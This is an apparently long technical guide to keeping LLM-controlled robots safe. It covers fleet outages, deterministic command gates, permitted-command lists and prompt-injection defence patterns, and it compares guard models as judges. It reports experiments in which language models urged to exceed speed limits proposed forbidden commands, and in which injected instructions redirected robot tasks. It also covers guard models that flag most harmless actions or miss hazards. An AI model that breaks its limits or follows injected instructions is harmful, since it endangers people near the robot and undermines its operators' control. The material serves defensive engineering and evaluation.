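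The best-documented example of many robots in a fleet failing at once comes from robotaxis. They aren't commanded through an LLM as this delivery robot is, but many rely on central services. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck inside for nearly two hours, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so most of the fleet may have been unaffected.

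The police said only that the cause was a system failure. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stops to a lost connection with the cloud, which triggered a rule telling each car to stop where it was. Apollo Go's customer service also mentioned network abnormalities, according to EVMagz. This explanation is plausible but isn't an official finding. The failure also affected other companies, because China suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

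A central service can also become overloaded while it is still working. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's human staff for confirmation first. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But so many asked for confirmation at once that responses slowed and cars held up traffic. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a second-hand summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops lasting two minutes or more.

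The same thing could happen in a hospital during a fire alarm or a power cut. Within a few minutes, all 30 robots would encounter doors that were unexpectedly closed and request instructions from the same server. The operator has to plan server capacity for that peak, since average use is a poor guide to it.

### When the connection drops

The robot first has to recognise that it has lost the connection. The server can send a short message at regular intervals, and a program on the robot can start a timer whenever one fails to arrive. A missing message is better evidence than a slow LLM reply, since some ROSClaw turns took almost four seconds with the link working. What the robot should do next depends on its task and location.

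A robot that loses its connection can finish the job if everything it needs is onboard. Suppose the LLM has already sent Station 101 to the navigation software as a destination. If the map, sensors and route planner all run on the robot, the trip can continue without the LLM, but the operator can't cancel it. If the pharmacy discovers that the package contains the wrong medicine, the robot won't receive the message. Permission to continue should therefore have a time limit and cover only the current errand.

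The robot can hold its position and wait, which suits a short interruption. A wheeled robot at the side of a corridor can do this safely. In a doorway or a lift it may block a bed, so it would be better to move to a clear spot first. A humanoid has to keep balancing while it holds still, and an arm may have to keep supporting a load.

The robot can return to a charging station or another known place. This helps in a long outage, but the way back may be blocked or may pass through an area that has since closed. No one orders this trip at the time, so the builder has to include it in the permitted-command list beforehand.

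The robot can stop completely, which is the right choice if it has also lost its position or can no longer detect obstacles, because any further movement would be a guess. The Wuhan cars show why a robot shouldn't automatically stop every time it loses its connection, since a car standing still in a fast lane creates a new danger. The same commentary on the outage describes a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, that requires automated driving systems to control the car with their local software when communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails.

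Simple movement commands also need a time limit. If the last message before the interruption set a forward speed of 0.2 metres per second, the controller should stop the wheels when no new message arrives in time. Delayed commands may arrive when the connection returns. Somebody may have entered the corridor since the LLM produced a command to move forward eight seconds ago, so the robot should discard commands that are too old and send the LLM a new description of the situation.

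These are good reasons to put the command gate on the robot. A gate on the server can't check the movements that local software chooses during an outage, including the trip back to the charging station. It also relies on sensor readings delayed by the network, and the commands it approves are delayed again on their way to the robot. ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward movement when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 35 cm. At full speed the robot covers that distance in about a third of a second, so even 100 ms of network delay would use up a large part of that time.

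ROSClaw's gate can easily end up in the wrong place. It is in the plugin, which connects to the robot's own programs through the three types of link. If a builder runs the plugin on another computer, the gate runs there too, and an approved command can take up to 100 ms to reach the robot. The builder could keep this gate to reject bad calls early and add a second one on the robot, just before the controller. The second gate would also still apply if someone had tampered with the server.

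A deterministic gate needs little computing power, since it mainly compares names and numbers, so even a cheap robot can run one. But the gate also needs its data onboard. If the permitted-command list or the record of the current errand is stored only on the server, the gate can't complete its checks during an outage. It should then fail closed, refusing any command it can't check, and the robot couldn't finish the delivery or drive back. So before the robot leaves the pharmacy, it should have its own copy of the list, the authorized destination and the time that authorization ends.

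## How is a command checked against a permitted list?

When the delivery robot's LLM outputs a structured call, the command gate runs a fixed series of tests and stops at the first failure. This version is simplified, but a real one needn't be much longer.

```
gate(text, permitted, robot):
    decision, reason = decide(text, permitted, robot)
    write_log(time, text, decision, reason)
    return decision, reason

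decide(text, permitted, robot):
    call = parse(text)
    if parsing failed:                    return REFUSE, "unreadable call"
    if call.name not in permitted:        return REFUSE, "not on the list"

    rule = permitted[call.name]
    if a parameter is missing or extra:   return REFUSE, "wrong parameters"
    for each parameter p:
        if p has the wrong type:          return REFUSE, "wrong type"
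        if not (p.min <= p.value <= p.max):

return REFUSE, "out of range"

    state = robot.latest_state()
    if state is missing or too old:       return REFUSE, "state unknown"
    if not rule.safe(call, state):        return REFUSE, "unsafe right now"

    return ALLOW, "passed"
```

If the argument is a destination, the gate checks that it is in a set of station names instead of testing a range. After approving a call, the gate should pass on the parsed version it checked, because another program might parse the original text differently.

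A range test can miss an invalid value, depending on how it is written. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulated fault that turned a rover's coordinate into NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Every size comparison with NaN is false, so a test that refuses values above the maximum would let NaN through, while a test that allows only values between the minimum and maximum would reject it. In the experiment, validation rejected the coordinate and the rover did not move.

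The same experiments show why the gate must check the robot's state as well as the list. Without checks at dispatch, the system sent a bad command for all eight injected faults, and six of those commands moved a robot. One rover kept driving towards an invalid destination until the mission's 300-second deadline. In the two scenarios with an out-of-bounds destination, the error was in the request itself and every planner copied it correctly, so a better LLM wouldn't have helped.

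State rules can be ordinary code. *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (Viehmann, Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that raises a flag if either coordinate of a simulated turtle on a square canvas falls below 1 or rises above 10. This rule detects that the turtle has already left the safe area, whereas a gate would apply the same comparison to the position the command would lead to.

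A state check can only be as accurate as the state it receives. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026), a robot arm checked every planned motion for collisions against a 3D model of the scene. The arm still collided once in ten trials of moving fruit into a bowl, because the vision software had wrongly estimated an object's position near the edge of the camera's view.

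The log should record the original request, the proposed call, the issued command and the outcome as separate entries. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) separates the last three because issuing a valid command doesn't prove that the robot finished the job. The log also needs the original request because a replan can leave out part of it. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026), the fleet software reported that all robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point. A replan had dropped that robot from the set the software was checking, so only a comparison with the original request revealed the mistake.

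### Refusal by default

In the code above, `ALLOW` appears once, at the end, so the gate refuses anything the builder hasn't explicitly permitted. A list of forbidden commands, with everything else permitted, is weaker because somebody has to think of every harmful command beforehand.

Suppose the hospital forbids `record_video`, and a software update later adds `stream_camera`. A permitted list blocks the new command until somebody approves it, whereas a forbidden list lets it through until somebody notices it. The same movement can also have several names. Cardenas and colleagues mention alternative command topics, unvetted services and changes to settings as ways around a gate that only checks speeds on one topic.

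Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that both permitted and forbidden lists can be incomplete or out of date. If Station 104 is missing from the permitted list, the robot refuses a useful delivery and a nurse complains, but a dangerous command missing from a forbidden list may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

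### Tying the model to the list

A builder can also make the LLM less likely to propose commands outside the list, but prompting alone doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the list. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) found that even with examples in the prompt, an LLM sometimes produced actions the robot didn't have, or wording that was hard to split into steps.

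Their system, SayCan, avoided free text by scoring every skill on a fixed list. For an instruction i and a robot in state s, it chose the skill π with the highest value of

score(π) = p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here ℓ_π is the skill's text label. The first factor is the LLM's probability that the label is the right next step for the instruction. The second is the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state, which a separate trained network estimated. With invented numbers for the delivery robot before it has reached the pharmacy, the calculation might look like this:

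| Skill | LLM's probability | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the package | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Go to Pharmacy Desk A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to Station 101 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

After the robot goes to the pharmacy, the software adds that step to the LLM's input, and the scoring repeats until "done" has the highest score. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills and tested the system on 101 kitchen tasks. InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources Natural Language Robot Control Method SayCan* (2022) reports that the system planned the correct sequence 84% of the time.

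SayCan couldn't select an unlisted skill, but its formula had no way to refuse a command, because it always selected the highest-scoring skill, even if all the scores were tiny. To allow refusals, a builder would have to add a minimum score or a separate check. The builder would also need access to the LLM's probabilities, which a rented model may not provide.

The usual approach now is a schema, a formal description of the fields a call must have and the values each may take. An LLM generates text one token at a time, and the software that runs it can exclude any token that would break the schema. Hong and colleagues' pouring tool gives an idea of what such a description contains:

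- the target must be an object currently in the scene;
- the tilt must be between 0 and a fixed maximum;
- the duration must be a positive number.

The first condition changes whenever somebody moves a cup, so it must be checked again at run time. Hong and colleagues check the fields and types, then the ranges, then the object references, and reject the call if any check fails.

Restricting the output to a schema doesn't always improve it. Tuzov and colleagues gave several LLMs 44 fleet-control cases, five times each, with and without a schema for the response. These are the shares of the 220 responses that passed their checks:

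| Model | Without schema | With schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B, local | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, local | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, local | 87.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, hosted | 90.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hosted | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, hosted | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B, hosted | 93.2% | 95.0% |

It is unclear why the 9B model did so badly. The complete serving settings are missing and some hosted results may mix providers, so the schema may not be the cause. It seems wise to test the exact combination of model and software before relying on it.

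Checking a call against a schema also doesn't show whether a well-formed call is the right one. One of Tuzov and colleagues' operators asked for a column, with the robots one behind another. On a repeated request, the LLM produced positions for a line abreast, with one follower 1.5 metres to one side of the leader and two others 1.5 and 3 metres to the other side. Every field was valid, so the plan passed and the robots formed the wrong shape. The route planner then found no path for the group, but it might have found one in a wider space.

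The remaining option is to let the LLM write freely and validate the result afterwards. *HATS* (2026) describes a system that controls several robot arms. The system checks the finished plan against a schema and parameter limits, then returns any errors to the LLM for another attempt. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* describes a variation in which the LLM proposes several candidate motions at once and the software runs the highest-ranked one that passes, so a bad candidate doesn't always require another LLM turn.

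Builders can combine these methods, but they still need the gate. A schema often takes effect on the server that runs the LLM, while the gate can run on the robot and check the commands that arrive there.

### An LLM that only selects

In most of these designs, the LLM receives feedback, such as a sensor reading or a refusal, and can change its plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design, the action-selector pattern, in which the LLM translates a request into one or more predefined calls and never receives their results. They compare it to a switch statement, which selects one of several fixed branches in a program.

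On the delivery robot, the LLM would turn the nurse's sentence into `deliver(package, 101)` and then do nothing more. If the camera later picked up the printed notice about Station 103, the text would never reach the LLM, so the notice couldn't change the destination. This protects completely against instructions hidden in results or surroundings, as long as no other part of the robot acts on them.

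Checking a command against a permitted list ensures only that the result is a predefined action. A visitor who speaks to the robot can still try to obtain any action on the list, so a separate check must decide whether that visitor may give orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a customer-service chatbot that uses embeddings to compare each request with a list of approved requests. An attacker might manipulate the comparison, but the system would still run something from the approved list.

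Restricting an LLM to permitted commands makes the system less flexible. That chatbot would refuse a reasonable request if its developers hadn't thought of anything similar. In an assistant for finding and moving computer files, the pattern shifts most of the work to whoever writes the predefined commands and loses most of the LLM's ability to search by rough description. The delivery robot's LLM couldn't respond to a broken lift, so a programmer would have to write ordinary code beforehand to choose another route or call for help.

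Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a less strict pattern called plan-then-execute. The LLM fixes its sequence of calls before any untrusted text arrives, and later results can supply parameters but can't add steps. The notice couldn't add a trip, but it could change the destination if the plan had left that field open.

Another possibility is to return only a value from a short fixed set, such as ARRIVED or BLOCKED. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar restriction elsewhere, limiting one LLM's output to a number or a yes-or-no value so that it can't carry instructions to another. This would allow some replanning without letting the text of a notice reach the LLM that does it.

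### ROSClaw's policy for a small robot

ROSClaw is much more flexible than an action selector. Its LLM sees camera images, laser readings and refusals, and its eight tools can in principle reach anything in the robot's ROS 2 software. The permitted-command list therefore has to do more of the work. In their experiments with TurtleBot3, the small wheeled robot, Cardenas and colleagues used this policy:

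| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Publish a velocity to `/cmd_vel` | Allow up to 1.0 m/s and 1.5 rad/s |
| Send a goal to `/navigate_to_pose` | Allow |
| Read the odometry, laser scanner or camera | Allow |
| Call a service | Refuse |
| Change a setting | Refuse |
| Use any other interface | Refuse |

The policy lists the tool together with the interface it may use. The tool's name alone wouldn't be enough, since "publish" covers both harmless status messages and motor commands.

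If a new service appears in ROSClaw's manifest, the LLM still can't use it until a person adds it to the permitted list. The ban on changing settings matters because a robot's navigation software may store its own speed limit as a setting. An LLM that could change that limit might make the robot drive faster without publishing an excessive velocity command.

In the earlier request for 1.5 metres per second, the call parses, the publish tool is on the list, `/cmd_vel` is a permitted topic and the speed is a number. But 1.5 is above the 1.0 limit, so the request fails the range test, and the gate refuses it and returns the reason.

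Suppose the LLM tries again with a speed of 0.8, and a trolley is now 30 cm ahead. The speed is now allowed, but if the builder has switched on the optional obstacle guard, the gate rejects the command because the trolley is inside the 35 cm limit. Slowing to 0.5 wouldn't help, so the LLM has to wait, turn or choose another route. It can only work that out if the second refusal gives a different reason from the first.

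The gate could instead reduce 1.5 to 1.0 and let the command through. This saves a turn, but it can disrupt the rest of the plan. If the LLM meant to travel three metres by driving for two seconds, the robot would stop after two metres. Automatic changes are easier to justify when the changed command still fulfils the order. In one of Tuzov and colleagues' simulations, two robots had the same drop-off point, so the software moved their goals 75 cm to either side. Both goals were still inside the 1.5-metre zone where a drop-off counted as successful.

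Recovery after a refusal can matter as much as the refusal. When Hong and colleagues removed the retry mechanism from their robot arm, its average success rate on four pouring tasks fell from 72.5% to 25.0%. Many of those failures were temporary, such as a grasp the arm couldn't reach from one angle but could from another. Each task had only ten trials, but the difference is large.

ROSClaw's speed limit applies to the total velocity, which matters on robots that can also move sideways. A command to move at 0.8 metres per second forwards and 0.8 sideways produces a total speed of about 1.13 metres per second, so the gate has to refuse it even though each number is below the limit of 1.0.

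The speed limit doesn't cover trips through the navigation software. A goal sent to `/navigate_to_pose` contains a position but no speed, so ROSClaw can only permit or refuse it. If ROSClaw permits it, the navigation software drives the robot under its own limits. Cardenas and colleagues say that workspace limits and collision avoidance need additional layers, although a builder could add forbidden zones to the gate.

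They report that no command outside the policy reached the robot in their tests. But they counted violations from the gate's own refusals, so their count would miss any dangerous command that the policy allowed.

### Checking the space ahead

A robot can stay under its speed limit and still drive into a bed. ROSClaw's obstacle guard uses one fixed distance, however far the robot means to travel. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, describe a rule that takes the length of the movement into account. Their robot has three commands: Move, Turn and Stop. The software permits a Move of distance d only if

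l(θ) − |d| ≥ D for every angle θ from −r to r

where l(θ) is the laser distance in direction θ, D is the safety distance, and r sets how far to either side of the robot's heading the rule applies. With a safety distance of 30 cm, a one-metre move needs every reading in that fan to be at least 1.3 metres. If the rule refuses, the LLM gets up to three more attempts, with information about the earlier failures, and then the mission ends.

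The fan shape makes r hard to choose. Suppose r is 30 degrees and the robot is one metre from a doorway 90 cm wide. The sides of the frame are about 24 degrees from the robot's heading and 1.1 metres away, so the rule blocks a one-metre move even if the robot fits. A table leg 30 cm ahead and 20 cm to the left is at about 34 degrees, outside the fan, so the rule misses it, although a robot 50 cm wide would hit it. Checking the strip of floor that the robot will cover avoids both errors.

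Another weakness is that the laser scan can be out of date by the time the robot moves. The formula uses the scan from the same step as the LLM's input, and the simulated system with the full set of protections took about 6.6 to 7.1 seconds to respond under attack. Somebody can walk in front of the robot in that time. A single response can also contain several movements, and after the first one the scan no longer matches the robot's position. A gate should take a new scan before each movement.

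Zhang and colleagues treat Turn and Stop as safe without checking them. That is reasonable for a small round robot in a room, but a long robot's corners swing outward when it turns, and an arm can do the same.

They tested the rule together with two other protections, a warning in the prompt and a record of earlier steps, so the results don't show how much the rule contributed. The LLM was GPT-4o, now an old model. In their scoring, a completed trial counts as 1, a timeout as at most 0.6 and an interrupted trial as at most 0.3. These are the average scores while the robot was receiving malicious instructions:

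| Test | Without protection | With all three |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful instructions, simulation | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Openly harmful instructions, real robot | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Instructions that redirect the task, simulation | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Instructions that redirect the task, real robot | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In simulation, the unprotected robot scored 0.50 without any attack, so the protections recovered nearly all the loss from openly harmful instructions but much less of the loss from redirection. The scores in the table are more informative than the 325% improvement in complex environments given in the abstract, which averages relative changes in very different measures. One of these, the attack detection rate among moving obstacles, rose from 0.02 to 0.44, a 2,100% increase.

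### Movements without names

All these checks need a command with a name or a stated distance, and a VLA's output may have neither. A gate can still limit the robot's speed, the region it moves in and the measured force.

These bounds can prevent some injuries, but they won't stop an arm from picking up the wrong medicine, because it may pick up either box from the same shelf with the same speed and force. The builder can restrict the instructions going into the VLA, as the wheelchair-arm system described earlier does, but the network may still carry out a permitted instruction badly.

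Checking only the instruction is risky. In the forum discussion *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, started by Julio, another robot developer reported that rewording an instruction had pushed a robot's policy outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 matched pairs, even though the new wording looked harmless. The claim is unpublished and has few details, but it supports Julio's design, which checks the proposed action against declared limits and has a separate layer that responds only to the robot's sensors.

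The same developer's safety test also raised an alarm in about 4% of harmless episodes. For a robot doing 50 jobs a day, that is about two unnecessary interruptions daily. A hospital would want to know this rate before installing such a gate, because staff who see frequent false alarms may look for a way to switch it off.

### How much should one command do?

The builder also has to decide how large each permitted command should be. For the delivery robot, there are at least these possibilities:

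| Command | What the gate can check easily | What it can't check from the call |
|---|---|---|
| `drive(speed, turn)` | Speed and nearby obstacles | Where the trip will end |
| `go_to(station)` | The destination | How the robot will drive there |
| `deliver(package, station)` | The package and the destination | When the cabinet will unlock |

A broad command is convenient for the LLM, but its name doesn't show everything the robot will do. If `deliver` unlocks the cabinet on arrival, a gate that approves the delivery also approves the unlocking, even if the corridor is empty. The builder could make `unlock_cabinet` a separate command and permit it only when the robot is at the station and a nurse has identified herself.

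Very narrow commands cause other problems. If the robot could only drive in ten-centimetre steps, a 100-metre trip would take 1,000 calls, or over half an hour at two seconds per LLM turn. Each step would also give the gate little information about the destination. A list can also be too narrow for the robot to complete its task, as OM1's four movement phrases were for the one-metre order. Commands that are harmless individually can also do harm in combination.

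Hong and colleagues chose a middle level, where the LLM can call skills such as picking up or placing an object but can't specify joint angles or a path. For each skill, ordinary code works through a fixed template (approach, grasp, lift) and checks the whole motion before the arm moves. To add a skill, someone has to write a new tool description and code a new template.

Their comparisons suggest that this level works best when the order of the skills is fixed too. With the same tools and checks, the LLM averaged 47.5% on the pouring tasks when it chose the order freely and 72.5% when it followed the standard sequence. A completely scripted robot averaged 50.0%. It did slightly better than the full system on the easiest task (90% against 80%) but much worse in the most cluttered scene (10% against 60%).

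*Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) divides the work similarly when the robot arm has to avoid an object. The LLM names the object, and ordinary code measures it, adds a safety margin and marks the space as forbidden. For a delivery robot, the LLM could name the bed to avoid, and the gate could set the minimum distance.

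## Can the language model itself enforce the list?

A language model follows a list of permitted commands most of the time, which isn't enough for a robot that works around patients. It can still help check commands. Builders use at least four designs, which differ in how much the decision to allow a command depends on a model.

| Design | What decides whether a command runs | How it typically fails |
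|---|---|---|
| List written into the prompt | The LLM that plans the task | It proposes a forbidden command and nothing stops it |
| Second model as judge | Another model | It misses a hazard or refuses harmless commands |
| Model describes hazards, fixed rules decide | Code that works from the model's description | The model leaves a hazard out |
| Deterministic gate alone | Code that works from the permitted-command list | The list permits something harmful |

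Huang and colleagues treat prompt hardening, oversight by several LLMs and runtime enforcement as separate kinds of defence, but one robot can use all three.

### The list in the prompt

Suppose the delivery robot has no gate, and its prompt contains the rule "never drive faster than 1.0 metre per second". *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule like this a "Pretty Please" policy. The paper accepts such rules as guidance for the LLM but warns against relying on them where ordinary code could enforce the same limit.

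The safety experiment by Cardenas and colleagues gives some idea of how often the rule would fail. ROSClaw's prompt includes the speed limits, and its log shows which forbidden calls would have reached a robot if there were no gate. Cardenas and colleagues wrote ten prompts urging a TurtleBot3 to exceed its limits, for example by demanding as much speed as possible. They gave each prompt ten times to each of four LLMs, in a fresh session each time.

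| Model | Prompts with at least one blocked call | 95% interval | Blocked calls per prompt | Median overspeed, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 4.7–16.4% | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 8.4–22.2% | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 22.5–40.9% | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 33.5–53.0% | 1.21 | 1.57 |

The overspeed column covers only prompts that led to a speed violation. For these prompts, the models made two to three forbidden proposals per prompt on average, so a single refusal often didn't stop a model from making another.

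The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could easily be chance (p = 0.29), but the gap between those two and Llama is too large to be chance. Cardenas and colleagues present the ranking as an illustration, since all four models were early-2026 versions. The intervals are calculated as if the 100 runs were independent, but the runs are ten prompts repeated ten times, so the rates for other prompts are less certain than the table suggests.

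Robots with more abilities gave the models more ways to break the rules. In tests with 50 runs per model, the share of prompts with a blocked call ranged from 12% to 48% on Unitree's Go2 quadruped and from 14% to 54% on its G1 humanoid.

No out-of-policy proposal reached a motor on any of the three robots, partly because only blocked calls counted as out of policy. If an LLM responded to a demand for speed by driving a robot towards a nurse at 0.95 metres per second, the gate would pass the call because the speed is within the limit. If the robot then hit her, the interception rate would still be 100%. The experiment shows that the gate enforced its rule. Testing whether the rule was sufficient would require defining harm independently, for instance as collisions, and counting how often it occurred.

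The comparison with ROSA, the system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tests more directly whether the prompt makes a difference. Cardenas and colleagues ran both systems with GPT-5.2, the same robot and the same enforced limits, and changed only what the model could read. These are the shares of prompts that led to a blocked call:

| System | Limits hidden from the model | Limits visible |
|---|---|---|
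| ROSA | 22% | 14% |
| ROSClaw | 12% | 9% |

Visible limits also reduced the number of blocked calls per prompt, from 0.52 to 0.34 in ROSA and from 0.27 to 0.18 in ROSClaw. Each percentage comes from 100 runs, so the drops in percentage amount to eight prompts for ROSA and three for ROSClaw, and chance may explain some of that. The change was larger for ROSA, whose model received the list of permitted interfaces along with the speed limits.

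A speed limit is an easy rule, since the LLM only has to compare two numbers. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested harder rules in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). In one example, the instructions limited the robot to lifting 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both. Given an image, the model then had to point to objects within these limits. Across 164 such tests, models from September 2025 pointed to a forbidden object 38.6 to 75% of the time. Every model improved when it could use more computation before answering.

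Those models are now a year old. *ARC* (2026) describes Google's newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, for Gemini Robotics 2, and points out that passing a test doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A deterministic gate would also have trouble with the weight rule, because a call to lift a box doesn't include the box's weight. The robot would have to measure the weight with a force sensor before code could apply the limit.

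*Physical Agentic AI* reports experiments that independently varied whether the planner received information about the robots' skills, locations and ordering rules, and whether a deterministic program checked each command. This information made plans much more realistic, but more than 20% of dispatches were still invalid without the checks. The checks reduced this rate to 0%, although one can again infer little from this about harmful commands that the rules allow.

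Giving the planner better information also changed the kind of mistake it made. A planner that doesn't know the list may invent a skill, which any gate will catch, but one that knows the list may substitute a valid entry for the one the user wanted. Suppose a nurse asks for medicine to be taken to Station 104, which isn't on the list, and the LLM selects Station 103 because it is listed. The call passes every test of form and range, and the medicine goes to the wrong place. The gate in *Physical Agentic AI* therefore compares the destination with the original request and rejects substitutions.

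A prompt also can't include facts that aren't known yet. One of the paper's rovers had to drive to a place that a drone had not yet found, so the prompt could not have included enough information to validate the destination. The software had to check it at dispatch.

Stating the limits in the prompt is still worthwhile. It takes only a few words and probably reduces forbidden proposals, which saves some of the turns that refusals would use up. The builder can generate the prompt and the gate's rules from one file, as *Physical Agentic AI* does, so that the two always agree. But the prompt can't guarantee that the next proposal will obey the limits, even if the last thousand did.

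### A second model as judge

The builder could instead send each proposed command to another model and ask whether it is safe. This second model can consider dangers that nobody wrote down. For example, watering a plant is normally harmless, but it is dangerous when the plant is directly above a power strip. A list of permitted commands would need a rule for that combination.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGuard*, trained a small model for this kind of case, in versions with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. Given an image and a proposed action, the model classifies whether the action is risky and identifies the type of risk and the hazard. The training data consisted of 15,100 pairs of generated images and actions. Some pairs kept the hazard but changed the action, for example to moving the power strip away, so that the model couldn't just flag every power strip.

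These are the shares of cases in which each model correctly decided whether the action was risky:

| Model | 329 real photographs | 563 generated images |
|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, 2B | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| EMBGuard, 4B | 54.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 61.4% |

The 4B version does about as well as much larger models, but it was wrong on 45.7% of the real photographs. On a smaller balanced sample it scored 50.5%, while people scored 85.6%. If half of that sample was risky and half harmless, then

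accuracy = ½ × (share of risky actions caught + 1 − share of harmless actions flagged)

A score of 50.5% means that the two shares differ by only one percentage point, so the guard's alarms were almost useless for telling risky actions from safe ones. For the human judges, the difference was about 71 points.

General-purpose models mostly erred towards caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of harmless cases as risky. In a simulation of household tasks, it caught 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its alarms were correct. Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard raises fewer false alarms, which was one of their main aims. Its overall accuracy on photographs implies that it also misses more of the real hazards in them.

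The guard built by Choi and colleagues takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per decision on a workstation graphics card, which is acceptable for a robot that plans in turns of about two seconds. The guard can't detect hazards outside the camera's view. It can only check actions described in words, so it can't check the raw movements of a vision-language-action model. They didn't test it on a physical robot.

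A guard that works well for ordinary software may do badly on a robot. *RoboSafe* (2025) adapted GuardAgent, a general-purpose guard for LLM agents, and the adapted guard scored 33% on average against hazardous instructions.

Some guards look for malicious orders instead of dangerous actions. Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* that detectors trained on ordinary chatbot attacks were right in only 52 to 73% of robot cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They then adapted the chatbot data using harmless examples from the robot's surroundings. The resulting detector stopped 98.85% of attacks on average and took about 0.08 seconds per decision.

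That figure comes from attacks they generated themselves. With one choice of image and text encoder, the method's accuracy in the driving tests was 0%, because the detector had learned the labels the wrong way round. Marchiori and colleagues note that reversing its answers would fix this. But the builder would need labelled attacks to discover the problem, and the method is intended for builders who have none.

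They also asked ordinary models to do the same job, and the accurate ones were slower. Two small versions of Qwen 2.5 VL answered in one to three seconds but caught almost none of the attacks. The 32-billion-parameter version caught all of them but took up to 250 seconds. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models also had perfect scores and took 10 to 17 seconds for a full sequence of images. Faster hardware would help, but such a judge could easily take longer than the planner.

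### Why the planner and the judge may miss the same thing

A second model adds less protection than it seems to if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. The chance that a dangerous command gets through is

P(through) = P(planner proposes it) × P(judge misses it, given that the planner proposed it)

A judge's average accuracy isn't enough to predict how often a dangerous command will reach the robot. As an invented example, suppose the planner proposes a dangerous command in 2% of cases and the judge misses 10% of dangerous commands in general. If their mistakes were unrelated, a dangerous command would reach the robot in 0.2% of cases. But if the judge misses 60% of the dangerous commands this planner proposes, the figure is 1.2%, six times as high.

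Models tend to make related mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. Upgrading both the planner and the judge could therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

One reason is shared training. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that models from one family often learn from similar data and have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a GPT-based judge can approve a clinical error that GPT models generally fail to recognize. If neither model has learned that a cleaning fluid is dangerous near an oxygen supply, the planner may propose carrying it there and the judge may approve the plan.

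Choosing a judge from another company probably helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a different kind of model, built to make decisions, and the LLMs repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The models were grading against written criteria, not supervising robots, and the paper couldn't separate the possible causes of the shared errors.

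The other reason is shared input, which is easier to fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that flagged an answer once it could read the three passages the answer was supposed to rely on. Similarly, if a robot's judge receives the same caption as the planner and that caption omits a child in the doorway, even a perfect judge will approve the movement. The builder can give the judge the original image, the laser readings and the operator's order instead of the planner's summary of them.

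### Hazards from a model, decisions from rules

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026) presents SafeGate, which checks an order before any planner turns it into steps. An LLM identifies hazards, but code makes the decision.

Suppose the hospital gives its robot an arm, and a nurse tells it to bring a patient a cup of hot tea. An LLM first fills in a hazard matrix with three levels and four categories. The task level covers only the order, the deployment level adds the surroundings, and the user level adds the robot's information about the patient. The categories at each level are physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. Consequential hazards are dangers that the action leaves behind even when it succeeds. Obi and colleagues adapted the categories from two ISO safety standards.

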